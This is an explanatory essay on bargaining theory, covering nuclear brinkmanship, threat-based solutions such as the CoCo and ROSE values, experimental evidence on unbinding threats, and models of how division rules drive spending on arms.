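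In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) accepted that a threat to choose disaster is hard to believe. Saying that one "may" carry it out is no better, because the opponent then knows that the threatener can still choose, and can guess what the choice will be. But the threat can work if the threatener does not fully control the final decision. A crisis might turn into a war through a false alarm, a misread intention or a subordinate's order. Even a well-run government cannot foresee all its own decisions, since they may depend on who is in the room and which studies are finished.

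Schelling therefore described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper, where anyone may slip and drag down the person roped to them, rather than a cliff edge where a leader can look down and decide whether to jump. Starting to rock a boat may be a believable threat even when threatening to capsize it and drown both passengers is not. In the pure case of such a threat, a roulette wheel would spin once a day and start a total war if the wrong number came up, and its owner could not switch it off until the other side complied.

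Even a small risk of total war can cancel the gain from an attack. If an attacker would lose 100 times what a disputed city is worth to it in a total war, a 1 percent chance of such a war cancels the whole gain from seizing the city. Seizing a city once without starting a total war doesn't show that the risk was imaginary, just as surviving Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

This changes the role of the American troops in Europe. Slantchev gives the usual account, in which they were a trip wire because a Soviet invasion would have killed so many Americans that the United States would have had to fight. Schelling instead compared them to a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the probability of total war rose as the attacker advanced. Forces too weak to win a limited war could deter an invasion because fighting them risked total war.

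In Schram's model, a higher risk of nuclear escalation can deter a challenger, but because the defender faces the risk too, it can also make the defender less willing to resist. This is a particular problem for a country protecting an ally. Automatic retaliation would remove the defender's temptation to back down, but Slantchev points out that a warning system sensitive enough to catch every attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a falling satellite.

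History gives some support to the idea that strength brings little bargaining advantage when a fight would be ruinous. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, quote Henry Kissinger's complaint in 1957 that the United States had never turned its nuclear superiority into a political advantage, although for some years it had been the only nuclear power. *Standoffs*, a chapter of the book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, argues that nuclear weapons are poor instruments of coercion. This evidence doesn't show that mutual ruin leads to equal shares, because states rarely bargain over a resource that neither of them holds yet. It fits at least as well with Powell's result that an existing division stays in place when neither side would gain by fighting.

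Conventional strength can still matter in a nuclear crisis. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) observes that leaders in some real crises faced a trade-off between power and risk, because using more force improved their prospects but made escalation more likely. It also observes that standard theories of nuclear crises give the military balance almost no role, largely by assumption. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a conventional threat against a nuclear-armed opponent can succeed, but only if the threatener has a limited operation that would work without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect.

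In Schram's model, the chance q of mutual destruction depends on p, because evenly matched armies tend to fight longer and a longer war leaves more time for an accident. Suppose the model's parameters make q equal to 50 percent at even odds. Then q falls to 39 percent if A has an 80 percent chance of winning a conventional war, and to 16 percent if that chance is 95 percent. If a nuclear exchange would destroy the prize but nothing else, and the war had no other costs, A's share under the formula would be 0.68 and 0.88 in these two cases, compared with 0.65 and about 0.73 if q stayed at 50 percent. A state at risk of nuclear escalation therefore has a motive to win quickly, which is how Schram explains why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 with overwhelming force instead of showing restraint.

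## Can a party gain by threatening destruction, and can the other refuse to pay?

In the examples so far, the damage from a failed negotiation has mostly been fixed, but a party can often choose how much damage to do. It may even prepare to do damage it would never want to do for its own sake, because it expects the other side to make concessions to prevent it. Whether this works depends on whether the other side believes the threat and how it responds to threats it believes.

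### Threats that set the disagreement point

Nash's first bargaining model took the disagreement point as given, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) lets the parties choose it. Each party first commits itself to a threat, an action it must carry out if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there to the Nash solution. Because both foresee this, each chooses its threat for its effect on the final agreement. Nash's 1950 draft of the paper describes two ways to derive the result, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation.

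The choice of threats becomes simple if the parties can pay each other and each values a dollar at a dollar. Let T be the most that they can earn together, and let d_A and d_B be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. The surplus is then T − d_A − d_B, and each party gets half of it on top of its disagreement payoff:

A's payoff = d_A + (T − d_A − d_B)/2 = T/2 + (d_A − d_B)/2

A cannot change T/2, so A picks the threat that makes d_A − d_B as large as possible, while B tries to make it as small as possible. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so by von Neumann's minmax theorem of 1928 the contest has a definite value. A can guarantee at least this value on average whatever B does, and B can prevent A from averaging more.

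Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, call the resulting division the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. It gives A half the best joint payoff plus half the value of the contest over the payoff difference. The parties never play the contest, but they use its value to work out how much the party in the weaker position should pay the other. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that all the major solutions with variable threats give this same division when two parties can transfer money.

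Suppose A and B can share $100 if they agree and otherwise get nothing, and A has some way of costing B $60.

| Threats | d_A | d_B | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A can cost B 60 for free | 0 | −60 | 80 | 20 |
| A can cost B 60, at a cost of 20 to itself | −20 | −60 | 70 | 30 |
| Each can cost the other 60 for free | −60 | −60 | 50 | 50 |

A threat is worth making here whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than it would hurt the threatener. The threatener gains 50 cents for each dollar of that difference, with no upper limit. If A could make B lose $200 without losing anything itself, B would give A the entire $100 and another $50.

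In the last section, a risk of mutual destruction moved the split towards the party with less to lose. That party therefore has a motive to create the risk by threatening destruction. If destruction would cost A $10 and B $50, the threat raises A's payoff from $50 to $70.

A threat can also look like ordinary business. In Kalai and Kalai's main example, two hot-dog sellers choose each day between an airport and a beach. The airport has 80 customers. The beach has 155 on sunny days and 30 on cloudy days, and one day in ten is sunny. One seller earns $2 per hot dog, while the other earns 20 cents but knows the weather in advance. If both go to the same place, they split the customers.

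When they act separately, the efficient seller always goes to the airport, and the informed seller joins it there except on sunny days. The efficient seller earns $88 a day on average and the informed seller earns $10.30. If they shared the forecast and sent the efficient seller wherever there are more customers, they could earn $182 together. The CoCo value gives the efficient seller $127 of this and the informed seller $55.

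The $55 comes partly from a threat. In the contest over the payoff difference, the informed seller does best by staying at the airport even on sunny days, only to take the other's customers. Averaged over all days, this would cost the informed seller $2.30 and the efficient seller $8. If the two instead equally split the gains over what they actually earn when acting separately, the informed seller would get about $52.

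### Destroying options while the talks continue

In Nash's model, a party carries out its threat only if the talks fail for good. But hostage-takers sometimes kill one hostage when a deadline passes and keep negotiating over the rest, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki before Japan surrendered. *Bargaining and Destructive Power* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2007) studies parties who can destroy possible agreements during the talks.

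The first example is a union and a firm. The union can stop maintaining the machines, which gradually eliminates the outcomes best for management. Management can switch to a technology that produces nothing unless the workers put in long hours, which eliminates the outcomes best for the union. Either side can therefore damage the other's prospects without giving up its own best outcomes.

The general model represents all available pairs of payoffs as a region on a graph. A's payoff runs along the horizontal axis and B's up the vertical axis, with the disagreement point at zero for both. The parties then take turns:

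1. The party whose turn it is may delete part of the region, up to a small fixed area.
2. The same party proposes one of the remaining points.
3. If the other party accepts, the talks end with that agreement. If not, it takes its own turn.

The disagreement point stays where it is throughout. In Nash's model, threats move the disagreement point and leave the possible agreements alone.

Dasgupta and Maskin solve the game backwards. Once the parties have cut the region down to a rectangle, they agree on its top right corner, which gives both of them the most that remains. Until then, A does best to cut from the top, where B's favourite outcomes are, and B does best to cut from the right. If they have equal power, they remove equal areas before they reach the rectangle. Both can foresee where its corner will be, so the first party proposes roughly that point at once and the other accepts.

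This corner is on the Pareto frontier, and a straight line to it from the disagreement point divides the original region into two equal areas. The line cuts the rectangle in half, and the strips the parties would have removed on either side are also equal in area.

The area-bisecting solution gives the two parties equal payoffs if the frontier is straight, but it can differ from the other solutions when the frontier bends. In the last section's example, a fight would leave nothing, A values a share at its square root and B values a share at its size. The area-bisecting solution then gives A about 36 percent of the resource, between the Nash solution's 33 percent and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's 38 percent.

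Dasgupta and Maskin also derive their solution from axioms. They keep Nash's scale invariance, symmetry and a weak form of Pareto optimality, but replace the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a deletion axiom. Under this axiom, cutting strips of equal area off the top and the right of the region should make neither party better off.

Only one solution meets these conditions. In units that make the area-bisecting point (1, 1), cutting off everything above it and everything to its right removes equal areas and leaves a square, where symmetry and Pareto optimality require the agreement (1, 1). If the parties had chosen any other point on the original frontier, one of them would have had less than 1, so the cut would have made that party better off, which the axiom rules out.

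If A can delete α times as much area per turn as B, the line no longer divides the region equally, and the part above it is α times as large as the part below. With a straight frontier, the parties' shares are in the same ratio as their destructive powers, so a party that can delete four times as much as the other gets 80 percent.

This split is proportional to each side's power to spoil the other's options. A guerrilla movement that would lose four battles out of five might still have more of that power than the government it is fighting. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both sides' power does not change the split. Under the CoCo value, by contrast, doubling both sides' capacity to do harm also doubles the amount the better-armed side can extract.

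In this model the parties settle in the first round because they know each other's destructive power. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest, though they only sketch the idea, that parties with less information would have to find out how much damage the other can do, and that strikes may partly serve this purpose. This could help to explain why some strikes last so long. In models where delay is the only weapon, parties with private information hold out only briefly if they can make offers quickly. Destruction often takes time even when making offers does not, so a strike that reveals destructive power could last longer.

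### An experiment with a "nuclear option"

In Nash's model, threats work because the parties have to carry them out. People usually have a choice, and carrying out a threat after talks have failed may bring only a loss. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, tested whether a party can still gain from a threat it doesn't have to carry out.

They recruited 742 people online, and each pair had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens by exchanging proposals. A pair that failed to agree received fallback payments of 30 to 60 tokens per person, which changed from round to round. In a second version of the experiment, one player, the holder, could respond to a failure to agree by cutting the other's payment to zero and their own to 9 tokens. In a third version, the holder could also switch this option on during the talks, which made a red frame flash on the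 other player's screen. People changed partners every round, and nobody learned until the end whether a holder had used the option, so holders could not build a reputation.

A holder who cared only about tokens would never use the option, and if the other player knew this, they would ignore it. But a binding threat could be very valuable. Suppose the holder's fallback is 30 tokens and the other player's is 60. Using the option would cost the holder 21 tokens and the other player 60, so under the CoCo value a binding threat would be worth 19.5 tokens to the holder. In the experiment, holders in this position earned about 2 tokens more than in the version without the option, or about 7 more if they could switch it on during the talks.

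This was the most favourable case for holders. Across all combinations of fallback payments, they earned no more than they would have without the option, while the other players lost about 2.5 tokens per round.

Holders did get better terms when they reached an agreement, but they lost these gains in two ways. First, some pairs agreed even though their fallback payments added up to more than 100 tokens, so they would have done better without a deal. In these cases, the option raised the rate of agreement by 10 percentage points, and by 24 points when holders could switch it on during the talks. It did not raise the rate in cases where a deal would have left the pair better off.

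The second was that some holders used the option. Fewer than 3 percent of encounters ended this way, and 85 percent of holders never used it. Among those who did, the most common reasons were retaliation (29 percent), curiosity (26 percent) and anger (22 percent). Holders used it more when they had less to lose and the other player had more. In most of the situations, the other players overestimated how often holders would use it.

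A threat is therefore partly believable even when nothing binds the threatener to carry it out, because they might react in anger. When holders switched the option on during the talks, the other player's offers rose by about 8 tokens. But the players were strangers who met once, played for a few dollars and were not professional negotiators, and only one side had the option. The experiment also deliberately ruled out reputation, and someone who bargains repeatedly in public can gain from being known to follow through.

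### Which threats deserve an answer?

Under the CoCo value, B pays A as if the threatened damage would happen. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, that this rewards people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. A gains $500 by threatening an action that makes no difference to A but that B would pay $1,000 to avoid. A chose this action as its fallback only because it expects B to settle. If talks sometimes broke down, A might wish it had chosen a different one.

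Diffractor traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the CoCo value, that gaining an extra option never makes a party worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. Installing a steering wheel can leave this driver worse off, because the opponent can start to demand that the driver swerve some of the time. By the same reasoning, B might pay a lot to escape a danger that A cannot help posing, but this gives B no reason to pay if A could choose not to pose it.

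As one remedy, Diffractor suggests a disagreement point at which each party does the best it can for itself, given what the other is doing. (The parties may also coordinate on a shared random signal, which makes this a *correlated equilibrium*.) In the $100 example, this rules out the threat that costs A $20 and returns the split to 50–50, because A would rather walk away with nothing than pay $20 to hurt B.

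A can still threaten harm that it loses nothing by carrying out, though, because hurting B and leaving B alone both count as best responses. Diffractor concedes that there are usually many possible fallbacks of this kind and no obvious way to choose between them. A reader of the post also pointed out that if only sincere fallbacks count, a party can gain by changing its preferences before the talks, for example by learning to enjoy the harm it would do.

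### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Even without threats, refusing every unfair offer is risky because people sincerely disagree about what is fair. If A thinks it deserves 55 percent, B thinks it deserves 50 percent, and neither will accept less, both get nothing because of a 5-point difference.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory, proposed a way around this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Under his proposal, a party should accept some unfair offers, but rarely enough that nobody profits from making them.

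Suppose A proposes a division of $100, and both get nothing if B refuses. B believes that $50 each is fair, but A proposes to keep $70. If B accepts with probability q, A expects $70q, which is less than $50 whenever q is below 5/7, or about 71 percent. So B accepts with probability just under 5/7, and A would have done better to propose an equal split.

| A proposes to keep | B accepts with a chance just under | A expects just under | B expects about |
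|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 91% | 50 | 41 |
| 70 | 71% | 50 | 21 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 6 |

B should reduce the chance slightly further as the demand grows, so that asking for more always leaves A a little worse off.

This policy knowingly accepts some lose-lose outcomes. When A proposes to keep $70, A can expect about $50 and B about $21. Both would do better with a sure 70–30 division, and an equal split would be slightly better for A and much better for B. B still refuses some of the time because B's policy affects what A proposes. If B accepted any offer, A could ask for $99. If B refused everything below $50, an honest proposer who thought 55–45 was fair would leave both with nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the two would keep about 91 percent of the money on average in that case.

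Yudkowsky's own example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played for four rounds. In each round, both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does, while a player who betrays a cooperating partner earns 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. The totals are (8, 8) if they never cooperate and (12, 12) if they always do. Player A considers (12, 12) fair, while player B considers (11, 13) fair. They might settle on (10, 11), which is worse for both players than either outcome. A can accept this because B gets less than the 12 that A thinks B deserves, so B has gained nothing by holding out. B can accept it for the same reason, since A gets less than the 11 that B thinks A deserves. A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, formalises the idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

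A refusal needs commitment just as a threat does. Once A has made a final offer, $30 is better for B than nothing, so B will refuse it only if B is following a policy it adopted earlier. Yudkowsky's rule uses this commitment to stop A from getting more than B considers fair, but A may have a different idea of what is fair. In Chicken, each driver can say that the other's refusal to swerve is the threat and that giving in would reward it, and if both reason this way, they will crash.

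Refusing also loses B much more money when A can do harm. In the earlier example, A can cost B $60 at no cost to itself, and demands $80 of the $100. To keep A's expected payoff below $50, B must accept with a probability below 5/8. If A carries out the threat whenever B refuses, B expects to lose about $10, since 5/8 × 20 − 3/8 × 60 = −10, whereas giving in would leave B with $20. If A knows B's policy and cares only about money, A has no reason to make the demand, and B can get $50. But if A doesn't know the policy, or committed itself to the demand before learning of it, B faces that expected loss.

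### The ROSE value

Diffractor went on to propose a bargaining solution that takes most of the profit out of threats. The ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction") starts, like the CoCo value, from half the best joint payoff. It then adds half the difference between what each party could extract if it moved first and the other simply responded in its own interest. For A, this extractable surplus is the largest value, over all of A's possible moves, of:

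(best joint payoff, given A's move) − (best payoff B could get for itself, given A's move)

A has to leave B at least as well off as B could make itself, and can keep the rest.

In the $100 example, a party that moves first can demand everything. If A does so, B gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses, and A extracts 100 − 0 = 100. B could extract the same amount by moving first, so the two figures cancel and each party gets $50.

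Suppose A makes its demand and also presses a button that costs B $60. The best joint payoff falls from $100 to $40, but the best B can get for itself also falls, from $0 to −$60. A can still extract 40 − (−60) = $100, so the ROSE value stays at $50 each. Diffractor proved that adding any number of such buttons, with any amount of damage, never changes the ROSE value, as long as each button costs nothing to press and does the same damage whatever the victim does.

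Strength still has some effect. With two parties, the ROSE value gives each at least what it could guarantee itself without the other's cooperation. A party that would really do well out of a war therefore receives at least what it could be sure of getting from one.

A worse disagreement point does not by itself change the terms. Suppose two people have agreed on a deal and then discover that sharks will eat them if they fail to agree. Diffractor advises keeping the deal, unless one of them was relying on the old alternative to limit what the other could ask for. A deal should also be at least as good for both people as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose any outcome that the loser would not walk away from. When they can't pay each other, several agreements may qualify as ROSE solutions, and the parties then have to bargain over which one to use.

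One reader objected that the ROSE value would ruin an honest baker. The baker has a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away, while the customer can only choose how much to pay. Under the ROSE value, the customer needs to offer only one cent, even if the loaf is worth $5 to them, because the baker has no use for it. Under the CoCo value, the price would be $2.50. If the ingredients cost $1, the baker needs a promise of payment before baking. A customer who was sure to want the loaf might promise $1.01, and one with an even chance of wanting it might promise to pay $2.02 if they turned out to want it. The baker then covers the cost but makes almost no profit.

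Withholding a loaf resembles a threat in that the baker gains nothing from it except influence over the price. The answer also depends on how one describes the sale. If the sale is a deal that requires both parties' consent, the ROSE value gives a price halfway between what the loaf is worth to the baker and what it is worth to the customer. Anyone who wants to reward producers but not extortionists has to decide which actions a party is entitled to withhold, and can't do so from the payoffs alone.

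Diffractor concedes a more serious weakness in that a party can still profit from threats that depend on what the victim does. Suppose B chooses between two projects. The first pays A $40 and B $60, and the second pays A nothing and B $70. Under the ROSE value, A pays B $10 to choose the first, leaving A with $30 and B with $70.

Then A finds a way to make only the second project disastrous for B. If A moves first, the best B can do for itself is now $60, so A can extract $40. If B moves first, B can still secure $70. Averaging the two cases gives A $35 and B $65, a gain of $5 for A. Making the disaster ten times worse would not increase A's gain, because the ROSE value never gives a party more than the highest payoff it could reach without being paid, which here is $40. Under the CoCo value, A would gain $25 from the same discovery.

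For this reason, Diffractor describes the ROSE value as threat-resistant rather than threat-immune. Diffractor has not shown that the value follows from more basic assumptions about how rational parties behave. Diffractor later reported working on a replacement that avoids conditional threats altogether, but had not finished it.

### What executed threats could cost

Someone who doubts that the other side will refuse to pay may make a threat, and then carry it out when the other side does refuse. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even a few such cases could do enormous harm. They ask whether groups with very different moral views could reach an excellent future by trading, and think the gains could be huge. They also expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would remove the problem of trust.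 But the ability to make binding commitments would also make threats more believable.

In their example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he complies or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, both sides can agree that the deal made things no worse.

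Carrying out threats could use few resources and still destroy most of the value of the future if bad things count for more than good ones. Suppose 1 percent of all resources go into carrying out threats and the other 99 percent are well spent. If a unit spent on harm subtracts as much value as a well-spent unit adds, the future is worth 98 percent of what it could have been. If it subtracts 50 times as much, the future is worth 49 percent, and if it subtracts more than 99 times as much, the future is worse than nothing.

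Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why bad things might count for so much. Some moral views give priority to preventing suffering. On others, there is a limit to how good things can get but no limit, or a much more distant one, to how bad they can get. If goods and bads are added up separately and both have limits of the same size, a large enough civilisation could reach both limits and end up with a total of zero. Terrible things might also take fewer resources to produce than wonderful ones.

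Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with better values may be less willing to threaten others, and so may gradually lose resources to those who do.

The argument is conditional. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how often future groups would carry out threats, and they say they haven't studied the question closely. Researchers have written little about it publicly, partly because they worry that spreading the ideas would make threats more common. The laboratory figure of under 3 percent can't be applied to groups negotiating about the far future, but it does show that some people will pay to hurt a bargaining partner when they have nothing to gain.

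If the argument is right, refusal is harder to recommend without reservation. Giving in encourages more threats, but a policy of refusing prevents them only if the people who might make them know about it and believe it. In the example where A demanded $80, A had a three-in-eight chance of carrying out the threat each time it failed to anticipate B's policy. If harm counts for 50 times as much as benefit, a refusal policy would have to deter almost all threats to be worthwhile. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats from being carried out, even at considerable sacrifice, but they are not sure that all the groups involved would accept a legal system that reliably did this, or that such a system would last.

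## What does a rule that rewards strength do before bargaining begins?

In most of the examples so far, A's chance of winning was fixed. But states buy weapons, litigants hire lawyers and unions build up strike funds to improve their chances, often long before anyone makes an offer. If a better chance of winning brings a larger share, each party has a reason to spend more, and neither gets this money back if they settle. The division rule therefore affects how much the parties have left as well as who gets what.

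### How much each side spends on arms

Skaperdas studies two parties who contest a prize worth T. They spend e_A and e_B on arms, measured in the same units as the prize, and A's chance of winning is its share of all the arms:

p = e_A / (e_A + e_B)

The parties can't make an enforceable agreement to limit their arms, but they expect to settle once they have armed. The settlement follows this rule:

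A's share = γp + (1 − γ)/2

The weight γ measures how much strength counts. If γ = 0, the parties divide the prize equally, whatever arms they have. If γ = 1, they use the proportional split. If γ equals φ, the fraction of the prize that would survive a fight, the rule gives the same shares that the four standard bargaining solutions give risk-neutral parties.

A's payoff, before adding any resources it already had, is T × [γp + (1 − γ)/2] − e_A. A keeps buying arms until one more unit would add only one unit to what it receives. Since an extra unit of arms raises p by e_B/(e_A + e_B)², A stops where:

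γT × e_B / (e_A + e_B)² = 1

B's condition is the same but with e_A in the numerator, so both parties must spend the same amount, e. The condition then becomes γT/(4e) = 1, so e = γT/4. With equal arms, each party receives T/2 and keeps (2 − γ)T/4 after subtracting the γT/4 it spent.

The table shows the results for a prize of 100, when a fight would destroy half of it.

| Rule | γ | Each side spends on arms | Each side receives | Each side keeps |
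|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard solutions | 0.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Proportional split | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

All three rules lead to an equal division because the parties are alike and arm equally. The rules differ only in how much the parties waste on arms beforehand. The proportional split leaves each side with half of what it would have kept if strength had not counted.

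The parties arm more heavily for a proportional settlement than for a war. If they expected to fight over this prize, they would spend only 12.5 each, because the winner would get only 50. They would still be worse off than under the proportional split, since each would be left with 12.5 on average after paying for arms.

Skaperdas points out that γ can also represent uncertainty about the rule. If the parties think a mediator will propose either an equal division or a proportional one, with even odds, they arm as if γ were 0.5. A mediator known to favour the proportional split can therefore cause an arms build-up before the talks start.

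### When equal division invites an attack

If neither side has any arms, a party that buys a single rifle is certain to win a fight. It would get the part of the prize that survives, φT, at almost no cost. When φ is above 0.5, this is more than half the prize, so a rule that ignores strength completely gives each party a reason to attack.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, calculate how much weight strength needs to have. When φ is above 0.5, neither party gains by arming for a surprise war as long as:

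γ ≥ 1 − 2√(φ(1 − φ))

If a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, φ is 0.8 and γ must be at least 0.2. With a prize of 100 and γ at 0.2, each party spends 5 on arms and keeps 45. A party that planned to attack would need more arms to overcome the other's 5, and even the most profitable build-up would leave it with the same 45 on average. The standard solutions use γ = 0.8, so each party spends 20 and keeps 30, while the proportional split leaves each with 25.

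Strength therefore has to affect the shares when fights are not very destructive, but usually much less than it does under a proportional split. The minimum γ rises to 0.4 when a fight would destroy a tenth of the prize and reaches 1 only when it would destroy nothing.

A community might sustain a lower γ than this if its members deal with each other repeatedly and can punish anyone who breaks the custom. Skaperdas and Vaidya think this is more likely in small societies. Larger ones can reduce arming by putting property out of dispute. If courts or treaties secure half of the contested property, spending on arms falls by half. Skaperdas and Vaidya therefore expect more arming as international law weakens. They contrast the 1991 war against Iraq, which the UN Security Council authorised, with the 2003 invasion, which it did not.

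### Why some bargaining solutions lead to more arms

The standard bargaining solutions give parties different incentives to arm when the Pareto frontier is not a straight line. A solution that is better for one party is worse for the other if the frontier is fixed, but both may do better under the same solution if it leads them to waste less on arms.

Anbarci and colleagues compared three bargaining solutions for two identical parties who contest some land and divide their labour between making arms and farming. Both parties do best under the equal-sacrifice solution, worse under Kalai–Smorodinsky and worst under split-the-surplus. Each party gets half the land under all three, but the solutions that leave them worse off lead them to put more labour into arms and less into farming.

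The ranking depends on who bears the loss from an extra weapon. Under split-the-surplus, the settlement depends directly on each party's disagreement payoff, which a weapon improves for its owner. The weapon also takes labour away from the owner's farming, but this shrinks the surplus that both parties divide, so the other side bears part of the loss. Under the equal-sacrifice solution, the settlement depends on each party's best possible payoff. A weapon reduces its owner's best payoff by taking labour away from the farm, and helps only indirectly, by reducing the rival's best payoff. Kalai–Smorodinsky is in between because it uses both the disagreement point and the best payoffs.

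In one example of this model, each party has one unit of labour, and they dispute one unit of land. A harvest equals the square root of land times labour. A fight would not damage the land.

| Rule | Labour spent on arms | Each party's harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-sacrifice | 27% | 0.60 |
| Proportional split | 33% | 0.58 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35% | 0.57 |
| Nash | 35% | 0.57 |
| Split-the-surplus | 45% | 0.52 |

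The proportional split leads to slightly less arming than three of the four solutions here. Near even odds, those solutions raise a party's share more in response to extra arms than the proportional split does. This response is weaker when a fight would destroy more. If a fight would ruin half the land, arming under the Nash solution falls to 25 percent of each party's labour, while under the proportional split it is still 33 percent. Split-the-surplus remains worse than both, at 40 percent. The case against the proportional split is therefore strongest when a fight would do a lot of damage.

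The ranking can fail if the parties are very different. The solutions then give them different amounts of land, so one party may prefer a rule that wastes more but gives it a larger share. In simulations, Anbarci and colleagues found that this happened only when the differences were substantial. Neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai–Smorodinsky was ever the best solution for both parties.

These results suggest that norms against threats can be useful. Diplomats often condemn threats while their own governments keep armies, and Japan has "self-defence" forces despite a constitution that renounces the threat or use of force. Anbarci and colleagues argue that condemning or renouncing threats can help sustain an expectation that settlements will not closely follow the parties' capacity to fight, and that this expectation gives the parties less reason to buy arms. They take no position on whether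 it is hypocritical to do this while keeping armed forces.

Skaperdas uses the same reasoning to connect two schools of international relations. Realists think military power largely decides what states get, while constructivists emphasise shared norms. In these models both matter, because the norm for choosing among acceptable agreements affects how much power each party wants to acquire.

### Trade can make arms pointless

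*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) adds to the problem the possibility that a party that takes everything may have nobody left to trade with. Two identical countries each have some of a resource, such as oil or land. They spend part of it on arms and contest the rest. If they settle, each turns its share into a different product and they trade, but a war would end that trade.

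The gains from trade depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one country's product can replace the other's. A low σ means the products are very different and trade is valuable. When σ is below 2, each country would prefer having half the resource and a trading partner to having the whole resource and no trading partner.

The next table shows the share of its resource that each country spends on arms, for one case on each side of that line.

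| | Smaller gains from trade (σ = 3) | Larger gains from trade (σ = 1.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of half the resource with trade, if all of it without trade is worth 1 | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| Arms if they expect war | 50% | 50% |
| Arms under split-the-surplus | 41% | 28% or 0 |
| Arms under Nash | 37% | 12% |
| Arms under equal-sacrifice | 31% | 0 |

Under the equal-sacrifice solution, the countries don't arm when σ is 2 or less. Each country's best outcome is then to take more than half the resource but leave the other enough to be a useful trading partner. This outcome doesn't depend on what either could win in a war, so arms can't improve the settlement.

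Split-the-surplus allows two outcomes when σ is between 1.5 and 2. If both countries are unarmed, neither wants to arm, because even a tiny arsenal would bring it nearly all the resource and ruin its trade. But if one country is armed, the other wants to arm too, and both can end up with costly arsenals. When σ is below 1.5, the unarmed outcome disappears. The rule then leaves even an unarmed country enough of the resource to trade with, so the other country can gain by arming.

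The Nash solution always leads to some arming because the war payoffs still affect the shares. As a result, the Nash solution is better for both countries than split-the-surplus when both rules lead to arming, but worse when split-the-surplus leads to disarmament.

War never breaks out in this model, but the countries interact only once. Garfinkel and Syropoulos caution that if they had to negotiate again every year, they might have to keep paying for arms, and a war that removed one of them for good could look cheaper. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that trade also makes a possible enemy richer and better able to arm. In one model they cite, a much larger country stops trading with a smaller rival for this reason. Studies of whether trade has made countries more peaceful have mixed results.

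### The poorer side often fights harder

A rule that rewards strength may not favour the rich, even though they can buy more arms. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the conflict.

*Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, gives a simple version. Two nations compete for an outside prize worth 100, and a nation's chance of winning is again its share of all the arms. One has resources of 400 and the other has 25. Each does best to spend 25 on arms, because the benefit of another weapon depends on the prize and the rival's arms, not on its owner's wealth. Each nation therefore has an even chance of winning and gains 25 on average. The poor nation spends everything it has and doubles its wealth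 on average, while the rich one spends a sixteenth of its resources and gains about 6 percent.

The proportional split gives the same average result if the nations settle. A rule that seems to favour the powerful can therefore narrow the gap between rich and poor, although the two nations waste half the prize on arms.

If the poor nation has less than a quarter of the prize's value, it can't match its rival's spending. If it has 4, it spends it all, while the rich nation spends 16 and wins four times out of five. On average, the rich nation gains 64 and the poor one 16. The poor nation still catches up in relative terms, since its average wealth rises from 4 to 20 while the rich nation's rises from 400 to 464. If both nations have less than a quarter of the prize's value, both spend everything and their average gains are proportional to what they had.

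Hirshleifer's paradox also fails when conflict is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in arms brings a much larger lead in the chance of winning. The richer side then gains relative to the poorer one. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) cite Vietnam as a notable case of a small nation defeating a larger one, and they also found support for the paradox in the laboratory, where they could control each side's resources.

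Productivity can have a similar effect to wealth. Skaperdas and Vaidya consider two people with equal resources who can each make weapons or a useful good. The person whose good is worth more gives up more by making each weapon, so that person makes fewer weapons and ends up with the smaller share of what the two produce. If property were secure, the more productive person would earn more.

A rule that rewards strength can discourage useful work and even useful inventions. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a model in which people reject a better technology, even when it is free, because using it would weaken them in conflict. They suggest this may help explain why the Romans had the water mill by the first century but Europe did not generally adopt it until the eleventh. Warriors and lords who lived better than the peasants they ruled are a more direct example of people gaining more from strength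 than from production.

### Why would the stronger party agree?

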